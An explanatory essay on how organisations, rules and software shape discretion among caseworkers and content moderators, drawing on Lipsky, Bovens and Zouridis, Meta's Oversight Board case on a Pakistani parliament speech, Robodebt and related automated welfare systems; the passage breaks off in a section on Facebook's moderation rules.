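# How organisations, rules and software shape human discretion in online moderation and public administration

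## What discretion is and where officials and moderators exercise it

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose among courses of action, within the limits that someone actually enforces. A welfare caseworker exercises it when she decides whether to accept a claimant's explanation for a missing payslip, and a police officer does so when he lets a speeding driver go with a warning. Reviewers and volunteer moderators exercise it on online platforms. A reviewer is a paid worker who decides whether posts break the platform's rules, and a volunteer moderator is an unpaid user who runs an online community and enforces its rules. These jobs differ considerably in pay, training and legal standing, but all involve applying general instructions to many particular cases, mostly out of sight of whoever wrote the instructions.

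How much choice officials and moderators have depends on the organisation they work in, the rules they apply and the tools they use, which increasingly include software that sorts, scores or decides cases. These influences interact, so a generous exception in the rules is of little use to a worker whose screen does not show the facts needed to apply it, or whose manager counts every exception as an error.

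### Definitions from law

Researchers who study public officials often quote a definition by Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law. Davis wrote in 1969 that an officer has discretion wherever the "effective limits on his power" leave him free to choose among courses of action and inaction (quoted in Hupe 2013, *Dimensions of Discretion*). Because only effective limits count, a prohibition that nobody enforces does not reduce discretion in Davis's sense. Including inaction matters because many official choices are decisions to leave things alone. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, cites a field study in which the police released roughly half of the people they suspected of crimes, and a supervisor who reads only arrest reports would not see those decisions.

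The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin focused more on how a decision-maker relates to the standards meant to guide him. Schneider explains that Dworkin distinguished three senses of discretion. In the two "weak" senses, an official has discretion because he must use judgment to apply the standards, or because no other official can review and reverse his decision. In the "strong" sense, the standards that bind the official leave him free to decide either way. In Dworkin's example, a sergeant told to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, because he must judge who they are and can get it wrong. If he is told to take any five men, he has strong discretion, because any five he picks would satisfy the order.

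The distinction applies fairly well to platforms. A reviewer who has to tell a threat from a figure of speech is in much the same position as the sergeant looking for experienced men. The company has something much closer to strong discretion when it decides whether its rules should contain an exception for journalism.

### Choice on paper and choice in practice

Davis's stress on effective limits suggests a further distinction, between formal and effective discretion. Formal discretion is the choice that law, policy or a job description grants. Effective discretion is the choice a person can exercise in practice, given time, information, tools and the risk of penalty. Hupe reports a similar distinction from Tony Evans, who studies social work, between *de jure* discretion, which is an officially recognised authority to decide, and *de facto* discretion, which is the power to act, whether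 or not anyone has recognised it.

Suppose a caseworker handles benefit claims that software has scored for fraud risk. Her job description lets her depart from the score whenever she sees good reason, but she has four minutes per case. Reading the score and the summary takes one minute, so she finishes early if she accepts the score. Reading the claimant's letters and bank statements would take another ten, and the agency wants a written justification for any departure, which takes three more. Examining the file and disagreeing with the score therefore takes fourteen minutes, the time allotted to three and a half claims. Although her formal discretion is complete, she has almost no effective discretion unless the mistake is visible on the first screen.

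Officials can also have more discretion in practice than the rules formally give them. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, pointed out that welfare regulations in the United States were so long and changed so often that nobody could expect workers to follow more than the most basic ones. Statutes specified police work so closely that officers could not arrest people for every infraction they saw. Workers in that position choose which rules to invoke. Lipsky also described Boston judges who sent more defendants to pretrial diversion programmes (counselling or job training in place of prosecution) than the programmes could handle, sometimes without regard for their entry requirements. The administrators found it hard to refuse because they depended on the judges for referrals.

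Neither term describes what the worker then does. A caseworker with plenty of time may still follow the score in every case because she always finds it right. Hupe complains that research on officials uses "discretion" to mean both the freedom that rule-makers grant and the behaviour that this freedom is supposed to explain.

### Why front-line workers make policy

Lipsky, an American political scientist, gave the field its name, street-level bureaucracy. He used the term for public services whose front-line workers in effect make policy by deciding individual cases. His main examples were schools, police forces, welfare departments and lower courts. Such workers have considerable discretion and are fairly independent of their superiors, and their separate decisions add up to the agency's behaviour. If every caseworker in an office treats a missed appointment as the withdrawal of a claim,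 that is the office's policy, whatever is in its manual.

Lipsky attributed these habits more to working conditions than to workers' attitudes. Workers have too many cases and too few resources to give each case the attention the job officially requires, so they invent shortcuts, which the public experiences as policy.

Lipsky thought managers mostly could not remove workers' discretion, because many situations are too complicated for a programmed response. No police officer, for example, could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. The public also wants agencies to be compassionate as well as impartial, so workers need room to respond to unusual circumstances. He added that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being. These effects help explain why discretion survives, but they do not show that it improves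 decisions.

Lipsky himself stated some of the theory's limits. Legislators and senior officials still fix benefit levels and eligibility categories, and an officer who processes gun permits has little to decide. A later critique, *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management*, faults him for paying too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion of their own and set the conditions for everyone below them. The objection seems right for the caseworker above, because someone else chose the four minutes.

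### Rules, standards and software

A rule settles in advance which facts lead to which outcome, as in "refuse anyone with savings above 10,000 euros". A standard names an aim or value and leaves its application to judgment, as in "pay where refusal would cause undue hardship". Two clerks will apply the savings rule in the same way, but they may well disagree about what counts as undue hardship. However, under the standard they could pay a claimant who has 10,050 euros and funeral costs to cover, whom the rule would require them to refuse.

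*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes this as a dilemma that street-level agencies face more acutely than other parts of government, since they have to treat everyone equally and also respond to each person's circumstances. Schneider doubts that anyone can prefer rules or discretion in every case. He thinks almost every important legal decision mixes the two, and that lawmakers have to grope towards a satisfactory mixture. Even a clerk applying the savings rule has to decide whether a half-share in an uncle's van counts as savings.

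Some software gives a recommendation, in the form of a score or proposed outcome, to a person who makes the decision. Green's examples include risk assessments that judges consult before sentencing and predictive models that help child-services workers choose which families to investigate. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Other software makes the final decision itself, and whatever choice remains then moves largely to the people who designed it. In 1980 Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", but welfare agencies have since used algorithms to determine eligibility for benefits.

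A program's recommendation can become a decision through its default, which is the outcome that takes effect if the person does nothing. Suppose a program suspends a payment unless a caseworker objects within ten days. Formally it only recommends the suspension, but in an office with a long backlog it will decide most cases because caseworkers won't review them in time.

### A benefit claim, from application to appeal

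A claim for income support typically starts with a form, and discretion begins when a clerk or a program checks it for completeness. Lipsky observed that clerks in welfare and public-housing agencies can influence who gets access to benefits, even though they work under formal rules and fairly close supervision. If a man who is sleeping rough leaves the address line blank, a clerk can accept his form, but an online form that rejects blank fields will block his claim unless its designers allowed for people without an address.

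The agency then checks what the claimant has written. Software may compare the claim with tax or bank records and give it a score. A caseworker decides which discrepancies to pursue, what documents to ask for and how long to wait for them. These steps come before the decision on the claim, but a demand for a document that the claimant cannot get may determine the outcome.

When a caseworker assesses a claim, rules usually fix the income limit and the amount payable. Standards tend to govern questions about conduct and relationships, such as whether the claimant has made reasonable efforts to find work or whether two people at one address form a household. A caseworker who is unsure about a file may ask a colleague. In research by Vincent Dubois, quoted by Hupe, an employee of a French welfare office described how colleagues ask each other "What would you do?" before they go to a manager.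 An office that settles doubts this way can develop a common practice that appears in no regulation and may differ from the practice in the next town's office.

If an agency refuses a claim, the claimant can usually ask it to reconsider, and can then appeal to a tribunal or court. In the United States, as Schneider notes, the Administrative Procedure Act gives courts considerable power to supervise agencies. But courts examine only the decisions that someone challenges. Lipsky described clients who weighed the value of demanding their rights against the risk of antagonising the workers they depended on. If a claimant gives up, the caseworker's decision is final. She then has discretion in one of Dworkin's weak senses, even though no statute grants it to her.

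### A post, from automated flag to Oversight Board

On a platform the path has similar stages, but the company builds nearly all of them. A well-documented example involves Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Most of the facts come from the Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024).

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a Facebook video of a speech that a politician from Balochistan had given in parliament the day before. The country was in political crisis, and the authorities had arrested former prime minister Imran Khan a week earlier. The politician described a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to calm the Nile's floods. He said things would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", according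 to Meta's notice of the case, *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). He counted himself among the guilty. Users shared the post about 20,000 times.

Meta's policy on violence and incitement prohibits threats that could lead to death. The company's internal guidelines for reviewers have also included an exception for content that condemns or raises awareness of such threats, which might include media reports. The prohibition resembles a rule, but the exception is a standard because someone has to judge a post's purpose to apply it.

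Between June and September 2023, Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as a possible violation. Each flag created a report and sent the post for review, leaving the outcome open. Reviewers who handle ordinary cases at scale examined two of the reports. One review found no violation, and the other found that the post broke the rules.

For many accounts, that second finding might have been enough to get the post removed. But this outlet was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts' posts an extra level of review, and the video stayed up while it waited. Meta's policy and subject-matter experts eventually reviewed the whole ten-minute speech, the caption (which called the speech powerful without endorsing it), the outlet's record, and its lack of ties to the politician. They concluded that the outlet was informing the public and that the speaker was using political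 hyperbole.

The second reviewer was not necessarily careless. Meta told the Board that it is hard to distinguish credible threats from other talk of violence when reviewing at scale, and that its expert teams consider context in more detail. Lack of time is part of the reason. In interview research on the in-house moderation team of a different, mid-size platform, Eadon describes work that requires discretion hundreds, if not thousands, of times a day. A moderator who makes a thousand decisions in eight hours has less than half a minute for each, which is too little to watch a ten-minute speech.

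The two tiers also had different formal powers. Meta said it would probably have kept the video up as newsworthy even without the awareness-raising exception. But the Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) records that only Meta's expert teams can apply the newsworthiness allowance. A reviewer who believed the speech was a real threat but that the public needed to hear it had no authority to leave it up on that ground.

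Meta then referred the case to the Board because it found the conflict between free expression and safety difficult. The Board asked the company 18 written questions, consulted linguistic and cultural experts and received three public comments. In one of these, *Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR (Pakistani Parliament Speech)*, written for the Digital Rights Foundation, Khan (2024) argued that Meta should have taken the video down. On 4 April 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up, in a binding ruling. By then, nearly eleven months had passed since the outlet posted the video, and the election that made the speech so sensitive had taken place in February.

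Organisation, rules and tools all contributed to that result. The flagging software kept returning the post to the queue, and each return gave a reviewer another chance to find a violation. The wording of the exception allowed for disagreement. Cross-check, an organisational arrangement unrelated to the video's content, prevented a single reviewer's decision from being final.

More senior reviewers do not always reach the decision that the Oversight Board prefers. In the child-abuse documentary case, automated and human review first left the post up. According to the Board, Meta's internal policy team later reversed that decision and removed the post, and the Board overturned the removal, with a minority dissenting. Volunteer moderators on Reddit, a discussion site, also disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million entries in the moderation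 logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. Some of the undisputed cases may be ones that no second moderator examined.

Meta is now shrinking the first human stage of its process. In March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers. In a statement quoted by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, Meta said that AI systems would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that people would still review some posts.

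### What "loosely regulated" means

Platforms are loosely regulated in that outsiders impose few duties on how they reach decisions, so each company sets most of the limits on its workers' discretion. Governments do make demands about content. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had restricted access within Pakistan to thousands of items that the authorities had reported under local law. But while a US agency answers to courts for how it decides, Meta's human-rights commitments rest on United Nations principles that the Board describes as a voluntary framework. Meta could therefore keep its awareness-raising exception in guidelines that users could not read. It published the exception in December 2023 on the Board's recommendation, which it was free to reject. Regulation is tightening in the European Union, where legislation now includes some requirements for human involvement in moderation,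 as *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) explains.

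## Who decides once rules are written into software

A caseworker applying a rule from a manual may misread it, forget it or decide that it does not fit the claimant, whereas a program applies the rule to every claim in the same way. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that such automation shifts discretion from front-line workers to the people who design the program. Much of the later research on automation in government either builds on their argument or looks for cases where it fails.

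### How discretion moves to designers

Some statutes have an if/then structure, such as "if a student lives away from home, then she receives the higher grant". Programmers can translate such a statute into a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to an outcome. They have much more trouble with a statute that only lists the interests an official should weigh.

Once a rule is in the program, the same data will produce the same outcome, whoever is on duty. Front-line workers cannot change the program. They may be able to influence the data entered into it, but if the grant application form has no field for a student's quarrel with her parents, the quarrel cannot affect her grant.

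System designers must make choices because the statute does not specify everything the program needs. Someone has to decide whether a student who goes home every weekend "lives away from home", and that decision then determines the grant of every such student. Bovens and Zouridis therefore described system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. In one of their examples, an administrative court rejected the way the designers of the Dutch student-grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses when turning them into an algorithm.

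However, the designers do not gain all of the discretion that the caseworker loses. She could make an exception for one student after hearing his story, but a designer can only make exceptions for types of student she has thought of in advance, so the power to respond to unforeseen facts may disappear. Bovens and Zouridis warned that a system could become so rigid that it was arbitrary. They proposed hardship clauses, which would let citizens point out circumstances that the algorithm does not account for. They also thought the designers' choices were closer to writing rules than to applying them, so they wanted parliament to be able to check how the statute was translated into a program, and the public to be able to read the decision trees.

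### Student grants and traffic fines

Bovens and Zouridis distinguished three stages of automation. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide the cases, and computers at most store records and print letters. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through software that structures the assessment and often proposes the outcome. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the cases, and the people who design it make the choices. A person looks at an individual case only if the citizen complains or objects.

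Dutch student grants passed through all three stages. Officials at the State Student Grants Department originally decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and they knew many of the students personally. They had wide discretion and did not always use it well. Some officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

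The department began to use computers in the mid-1960s, at first for jobs such as storing information and printing decisions. Even printing required some standardisation. Letter templates needed fixed categories of decision, which called for a standard method of assessment, which in turn determined what information the department had to collect. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but they had lost nearly all of their effective discretion and in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

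In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set detailed rules for the assessment, and form processors replaced the officials. They typed in the students' answers, and the computer made the decision and printed it. In another reorganisation about ten years later, the form processors began to disappear as well, because students increasingly entered their own data.

The change in traffic enforcement was more abrupt. Until 1990, Dutch speeding cases fell under criminal law, and a driver had several chances to find a sympathetic official. The police officer could let the driver off with a warning, the public prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Parliament then moved these offences into administrative law, and the government set up a central collection agency with a large computer system. A camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered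 the data, and the agency's computer sent the fine. Someone driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit paid a fixed amount. Under the old system a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this. Appeals went first to the prosecutor's office. In the early days the penalty notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

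In both cases the legislature changed the law and the agency changed its computers, so software was not the only cause, as Bovens and Zouridis acknowledged. They expected the transformation mainly in large, centralised agencies that apply if/then rules to thousands of similar cases, and only where managers who cared about efficiency backed the lawyers and system designers. They left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

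Bovens and Zouridis also cited research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system (a program that applies specialist rules) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggested that a screen-level bureaucracy might therefore be the worst of the three arrangements. If so, putting a person in front of the screen may not combine the benefits of automation and human judgment.

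### Designers eighteen years later

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found that the trend had continued. In 2014 the Dutch Social Insurance Bank decided 77% of applications for child benefit by computer. The tax authority did the same for about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the remaining 1.1 million or so, but fraud-risk rules in the software selected those returns, so officials had no say in which of the other 9.9 million should be examined.

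Agencies had also linked their systems. When parents registered a birth with their municipality, the data went to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepared an application for child benefit. Its decision then went to another agency, whose computers started an application for a means-tested supplement. An error early in this chain could affect several later decisions and be difficult to correct. In some systems, nobody could delete the code for a decision that the agency had withdrawn. They could only add a note that the code was wrong.

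At the traffic-fine agency, a small group of software developers worked in a separate building and suggested improvements, which management could accept or reject. Management had the formal discretion, but the developers had a good deal of effective discretion because they largely decided what management would consider. Data analysts had also gained influence. They searched tax and benefit records for patterns that might indicate fraud, and their results helped determine whom the agencies investigated.

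The child-benefit and tax systems were both old, and programmers had added to them for years. Even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Designers will have trouble changing a rule they cannot find, so much of the discretion in such a system may belong to people who left the agency long ago rather than to its current designers.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, is a much-cited example of what can happen when one choice of method replaces many individual checks. The scheme compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with tax office income records, and demanded repayment if the figures implied an overpayment. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records typically covered a whole year, so the scheme averaged the recorded income, assuming that people had earned it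 evenly over the period.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. Her income for the year is A$13,000, or an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights. Averaging therefore assigns A$6,500 of income to the period when she was on benefits and earned nothing. It also understates her earnings while she was working by the same amount, but this does not help her because she was not claiming benefits then.

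Under a simplified income test, her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 a fortnight would reduce it by A$200. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate a debt of A$2,600, although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$500 every fortnight, but it goes wrong for people whose income varies, such as casual workers and people who move in and out of jobs.

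Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was a reason for a compliance officer to investigate. The officer could ask an employer for payroll records and work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. The scheme largely removed this check. Recipients now had to find their payslips, sometimes from years earlier, and if they did not provide them, the system could use their average fortnightly income instead.

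Without the officers' investigations, the government could send out debt notices quickly. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, a little over A$4,000 each on average.

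A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income-calculation provisions of the Social Security Act (summarised in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). The commission made 57 recommendations (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

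The government had already settled a class action in 2020 and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, and the prime minister at the time, Scott Morrison, had apologised. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds to people who had already paid. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Robodebt supports the claim that discretion moves from the front line to designers, if "designers" includes the senior officials and ministers who approved the scheme as well as the programmers. It is harder to reconcile with another claim by Bovens and Zouridis, that information technology had "virtually perfected" the implementation of the law. A computer can apply its programmed rule perfectly, but Robodebt's programmed rule was not the one in the statute.

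Appeals did not correct the error either. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the scheme stayed in place, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the same method would still be used to calculate thousands more.

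### Can software give front-line workers more choice?

Robodebt removed a task from front-line workers, but other tools might increase their discretion. Researchers often describe the disagreement over technology's effect on discretion using two terms that they trace to a 2015 article by Buffat. The curtailment thesis is that information technology reduces or eliminates front-line discretion. The enablement thesis is that it gives workers better information, which helps them make their own decisions. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI can do both, and that it redistributes discretion between levels of an organisation.

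The enablement thesis is plausible because software can free up time. The caseworker with four minutes per claim needed fourteen to disagree with a fraud score. If software reliably settled three-quarters of the claims, she could spend sixteen minutes on each of the rest. But if the agency then dismissed three-quarters of its caseworkers, she would again have four minutes for each claim, and the claims would probably be harder.

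Goldsmith and Yang describe an example from research by Ranerup and Svensson. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software handled routine checks on applications for social assistance, which left caseworkers more time for clients. Caseworkers still made the final decision in cases that required professional judgment. They also worked with IT staff to adjust the automated rules when the software misclassified applications. This casts doubt on one of the premises above, because whether front-line workers can alter the program depends partly on whether their employer lets them.

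In a less encouraging case from the same survey, Danish employment caseworkers used predictions of long-term unemployment as one consideration among several and discussed borderline cases with colleagues, but some noticed that the scores made them more inclined to concentrate on "easier" clients. Goldsmith and Yang chose their examples to illustrate a conceptual argument, so the examples don't show how often software enlarges discretion in practice.

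In *Digital discretion*, a broader review, Busch and Henriksen covered 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. They concluded that using software to influence or replace officials' judgment can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. For instance, a welfare office might treat claimants more equally while its staff used their expertise less and had less contact with the people they served. How much choice a tool leaves workers therefore doesn't determine whether it improves the service.

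Discretion can also survive where managers do not notice it. Zouridis and colleagues discuss a study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that information technology had concealed officials' discretion instead of moving it elsewhere. In the subsidy programme they examined, the system recorded officials' decisions but not how much judgment went into them. An official might think hard about which of two boxes to tick on a form, for example, but the database would record only which one was ticked.

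The best direct test among these studies is a survey by de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*. They questioned inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority in autumn 2018, when the authority was introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered their observations, and the system produced a verdict on whether a business had complied with the rules. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from that verdict.

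Of the 549 inspectors in the final sample, only 82 used INSPECT. Those who did reported slightly less discretion, with a raw correlation of −0.11, or roughly 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. In the full statistical model, the effect had a p-value of 0.069, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. De Boer and Raaphorst counted it as support for their hypothesis because they accepted a threshold of 0.10.

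INSPECT users also emphasised rules and sanctions more, and took more account of the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors. Perceived discretion did not explain either difference. The system may have changed what inspectors concentrated on without making them feel less free.

This is fairly weak evidence for curtailment. The study measured perceived discretion with a single question about whether the authority's intervention policy felt like a "harness", and the question did not mention the software. The study also compared users with non-users at one point in time, so the two groups may have differed before INSPECT was introduced. It could not have followed them for long, because the responsible minister stopped the project in April 2019 over its cost and poor management.

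### Institutions or technology?

When similar software has different effects in different offices, differences between the offices may explain why. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compares six American systems and concludes that institutional design matters more than the type of model. He gives most weight to who bears the consequences when the system wrongly flags someone.

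Dedyaev mainly contrasts Michigan with Los Angeles County. In 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. It could label a claimant a fraudster and demand repayment with a large penalty without human involvement, and it falsely accused roughly 40,000 people. One administrative decision started these automatic accusations, but by his count undoing the damage took nine years and involved a ruling by the state's supreme court and a US$20 million settlement. Los Angeles County uses data from several agencies to predict who is at risk of becoming homeless, and offers those people help. If the prediction is wrong, the county may spend money on someone who would have managed without help, but nobody loses a benefit.

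The contrast between MiDAS and the Los Angeles system separates the effects of institutions from those of technology less cleanly than Dedyaev suggests. MiDAS was used to detect fraud and the Los Angeles system is used to find people to help, so their consequences would probably have differed under almost any management. Dedyaev also calls them the same class of model, but he does not include MiDAS in his list of systems that rely on predictive risk scores.

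Comparing Los Angeles with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more useful because both use predictive risk scores. Allegheny's scores help child-welfare staff screen reports about families. Dedyaev found that nine years of outside evaluations, press investigations and federal scrutiny did not change who bore the consequences of errors there or give families a way to appeal. The two counties use their scores for different purposes, but the comparison at least shows that a risk score does not determine how an agency uses it.

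Dedyaev also did all the coding himself, and the experimental results from Los Angeles were still unpublished when he wrote. At one point he attributes MiDAS to the pandemic, which began seven years after the system launched. The study is better at showing that agencies can use similar tools in different ways than at showing which institutional feature makes the difference.

An agency decides whether claimants will bear the consequences of errors before most of the technical work is done, and programmers may have no say in it. This adds something to the account of Bovens and Zouridis. A sympathetic designer does not solve a caseworker's problem if the agency has decided that anyone the system flags must prove their innocence.

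### Cases that nobody foresaw

Most of the programs so far have applied rules that somebody wrote, but agencies and platforms also use machine learning, in which a program derives its own criteria from examples. In 2019, Young, Bullock and Lecy introduced the term "artificial discretion" for the use of AI "to augment or automate the exercise of administrative discretion" (quoted in de Boer and Raaphorst). They distinguished deterministic tasks, which need only a few rules, from nondeterministic ones, in which values conflict or there is too much or too little information. Machines are better suited to deterministic tasks, but agencies use them for both kinds, often in the hope of reducing human bias.

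The term covers both a caseworker who gets useful advice from a program and one who loses her job to it, so it does not settle the dispute over whether software curtails or enables discretion. With machine learning, however, front-line workers can lose discretion without designers gaining full control. A programmer who writes a savings limit of 10,000 euros into a benefit system knows how it will treat a claimant with 10,050. Someone who trains a program on a million labelled posts chooses the examples and the goal, but cannot predict how it will treat every new post.

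Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, examined what happens when software that makes decisions directly about people meets an unfamiliar case. They called such software a "street-level algorithm" because, like Lipsky's front-line workers, it fills the gap between a general policy and a particular situation. A police officer who encounters something new can consider the law's purpose and adjust her understanding of it before she acts. An algorithm applies the category boundaries it learned from past cases. Its developers can retrain it only after it has made the decision, and often only after someone has complained.

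Their clearest example comes from Facebook, which banned nudity and in 2008 faced protests from mothers whose breastfeeding photographs it had removed. The company made an exception for breastfeeding, and its moderation team soon had to decide whether the baby had to be feeding at that moment, and whether the exception covered photographs showing an older child, an adult or an animal instead of a baby. The team could discuss the reasons for the exception before deciding. Facebook later used algorithms to detect nudity, which sorted each photograph according to their training.

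YouTube's system for withholding advertising revenue from unsuitable videos had a similar problem. It treated some videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit, even though they were about gender identity. Some creators found that the same video could earn money again after they removed the word "transgender" from its title. The system also missed violent imitations of children's cartoons, including videos of Peppa Pig being tortured at the dentist, and some of these reached YouTube's service for children.

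Alkhatib and Bernstein thought more training data would not fully solve the problem. Language and social attitudes change, and some combinations of circumstances are so rare that even a dataset ten times larger might contain only one more example. They recommended better appeals. YouTube could show a creator which earlier videos its system had classed as similar to hers, so that she could explain the difference, and compensate her for lost income if she was right. Better appeals matter more on a platform than in a government agency, because a YouTube creator relied mainly on the company's own procedure or on bad publicity, whereas a Dutch student could challenge the designers' reading of the travel rules in an administrative court.

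The comparison somewhat overstates how much human officials think about a rule's purpose. Overworked caseworkers take shortcuts, and a reviewer with a few seconds per post is unlikely to reflect on why the nudity rule exists. The contrast with software has also weakened since 2019, because language models given a policy as written instructions can reason about its purpose before they answer. The argument still applies to conventional classifiers, which sort posts into categories without reasoning about why the categories exist.

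Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, reply that Alkhatib and Bernstein focus too much on the algorithm alone. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French industrial monopoly with strict rules for almost everything. Despite the rules, nobody could predict when machines would break down. This gave the maintenance workers considerable power, because only they could repair the machines and they had some freedom to decide when and how. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect discretion in automated systems to be concentrated, similarly, wherever the software needs human judgment to produce a result.

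Virginia Eubanks's research on housing for homeless people in Los Angeles provides an example. One algorithm used survey answers to score applicants and rank them by need, and another matched them with available homes. Staff still had discretion in recording the answers, although the system formally left them little to decide. Agencies recorded answers differently, and some staff were influenced by an applicant's attitude or by their own ideas about how the system should work. Neither applicants nor managers were likely to notice this discretion.

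Pääkkönen and colleagues conclude that designers should identify the important points of uncertainty and leave room for human judgment there, so that people can deal with the algorithm's errors. In Robodebt, the obvious uncertainty was how a person's yearly income was spread across 26 fortnights. A system designed this way would have sent mismatches to an officer with the time to collect payslips and the authority to cancel the debt. The Los Angeles case suggests that the officer should also have to record her reasons, since hidden discretion can be as unfair as a rigid rule.

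Designers often let a program handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. But Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that algorithms can be highly confident about unfamiliar cases that they get wrong. The system that mistook a discussion of gender for sexual content might not have passed the case to a person. To catch such errors, an organisation also needs people to check some of the decisions the software made with high confidence.

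## How the wording of rules widens or narrows choice

A precise rule normally leaves a caseworker or reviewer less to decide than a broad standard does. But front-line workers usually work from manuals that may run to hundreds of pages, and when the instructions overlap or conflict, the worker has to choose which one to follow.

### Why Facebook wrote so many rules

In 2008 Facebook's reviewers had a one-page list of things to remove, such as nudity and images of Hitler. The last line was an instruction to take down "anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year and later led it, described the page to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that reported on Facebook's leaked internal rules in June 2017. By the time he left in 2013, the page had grown into a 15,000-word rulebook.

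The line about discomfort gave reviewers almost unlimited formal discretion, which was manageable while there were few of them. In 2009 Facebook had 12 people moderating for more than 120 million users. By 2018 it had about 7,500 reviewers, who handled more than 10 million posts a week. Willner told Vice for *The Impossible Job*, a 2018 investigation based on leaked training documents and interviews, that the company had tested telling reviewers to use their judgment. When two reviewers assessed the same posts without seeing each other's answers, they often disagreed. Without consistency, he said, "Facebook functionally has no policy". Monika Bickert, the head of policy, wanted reviewers in California and Dublin to check a post against the same list of criteria rather than decide for themselves what was hateful.

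Detailed criteria also made reviewers easier to train and check. Most had no expertise in the subjects they reviewed, and one told Vice that hardly anyone stayed a year, so Facebook needed instructions that newcomers could learn from slides. Facebook also audited every reviewer's work each week. An auditor can tell whether a post meets a listed criterion, but has no good way to mark a reviewer's discomfort as correct or incorrect.

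Users saw little of this detail. In an essay republished by the research institute Data & Society, the platform scholar Tarleton Gillespie discussed another 2017 leak, to the Guardian. Facebook's public standards at least sounded to him like "a series of defensible principles", whereas the unpublished material for contract reviewers showed a system full of "ad hoc distinctions and odd exceptions". He doubted that any such guidelines could look good once spelled out. He objected mainly that the public could read them only because of a leak. Facebook published a fuller version of its standards in April 2018 but kept some of the detail internal.

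### "Dirty" and "dirt"

One of these distinctions concerned insults to migrants. Facebook gave full protection from hate speech to groups defined by traits such as race, religion and sex. After large numbers of Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe, it added migrants as a "quasi-protected" group. Reviewers had to remove calls for violence against migrants and dehumanising generalisations about them, but leave up calls to exclude them and generalisations that were merely degrading.

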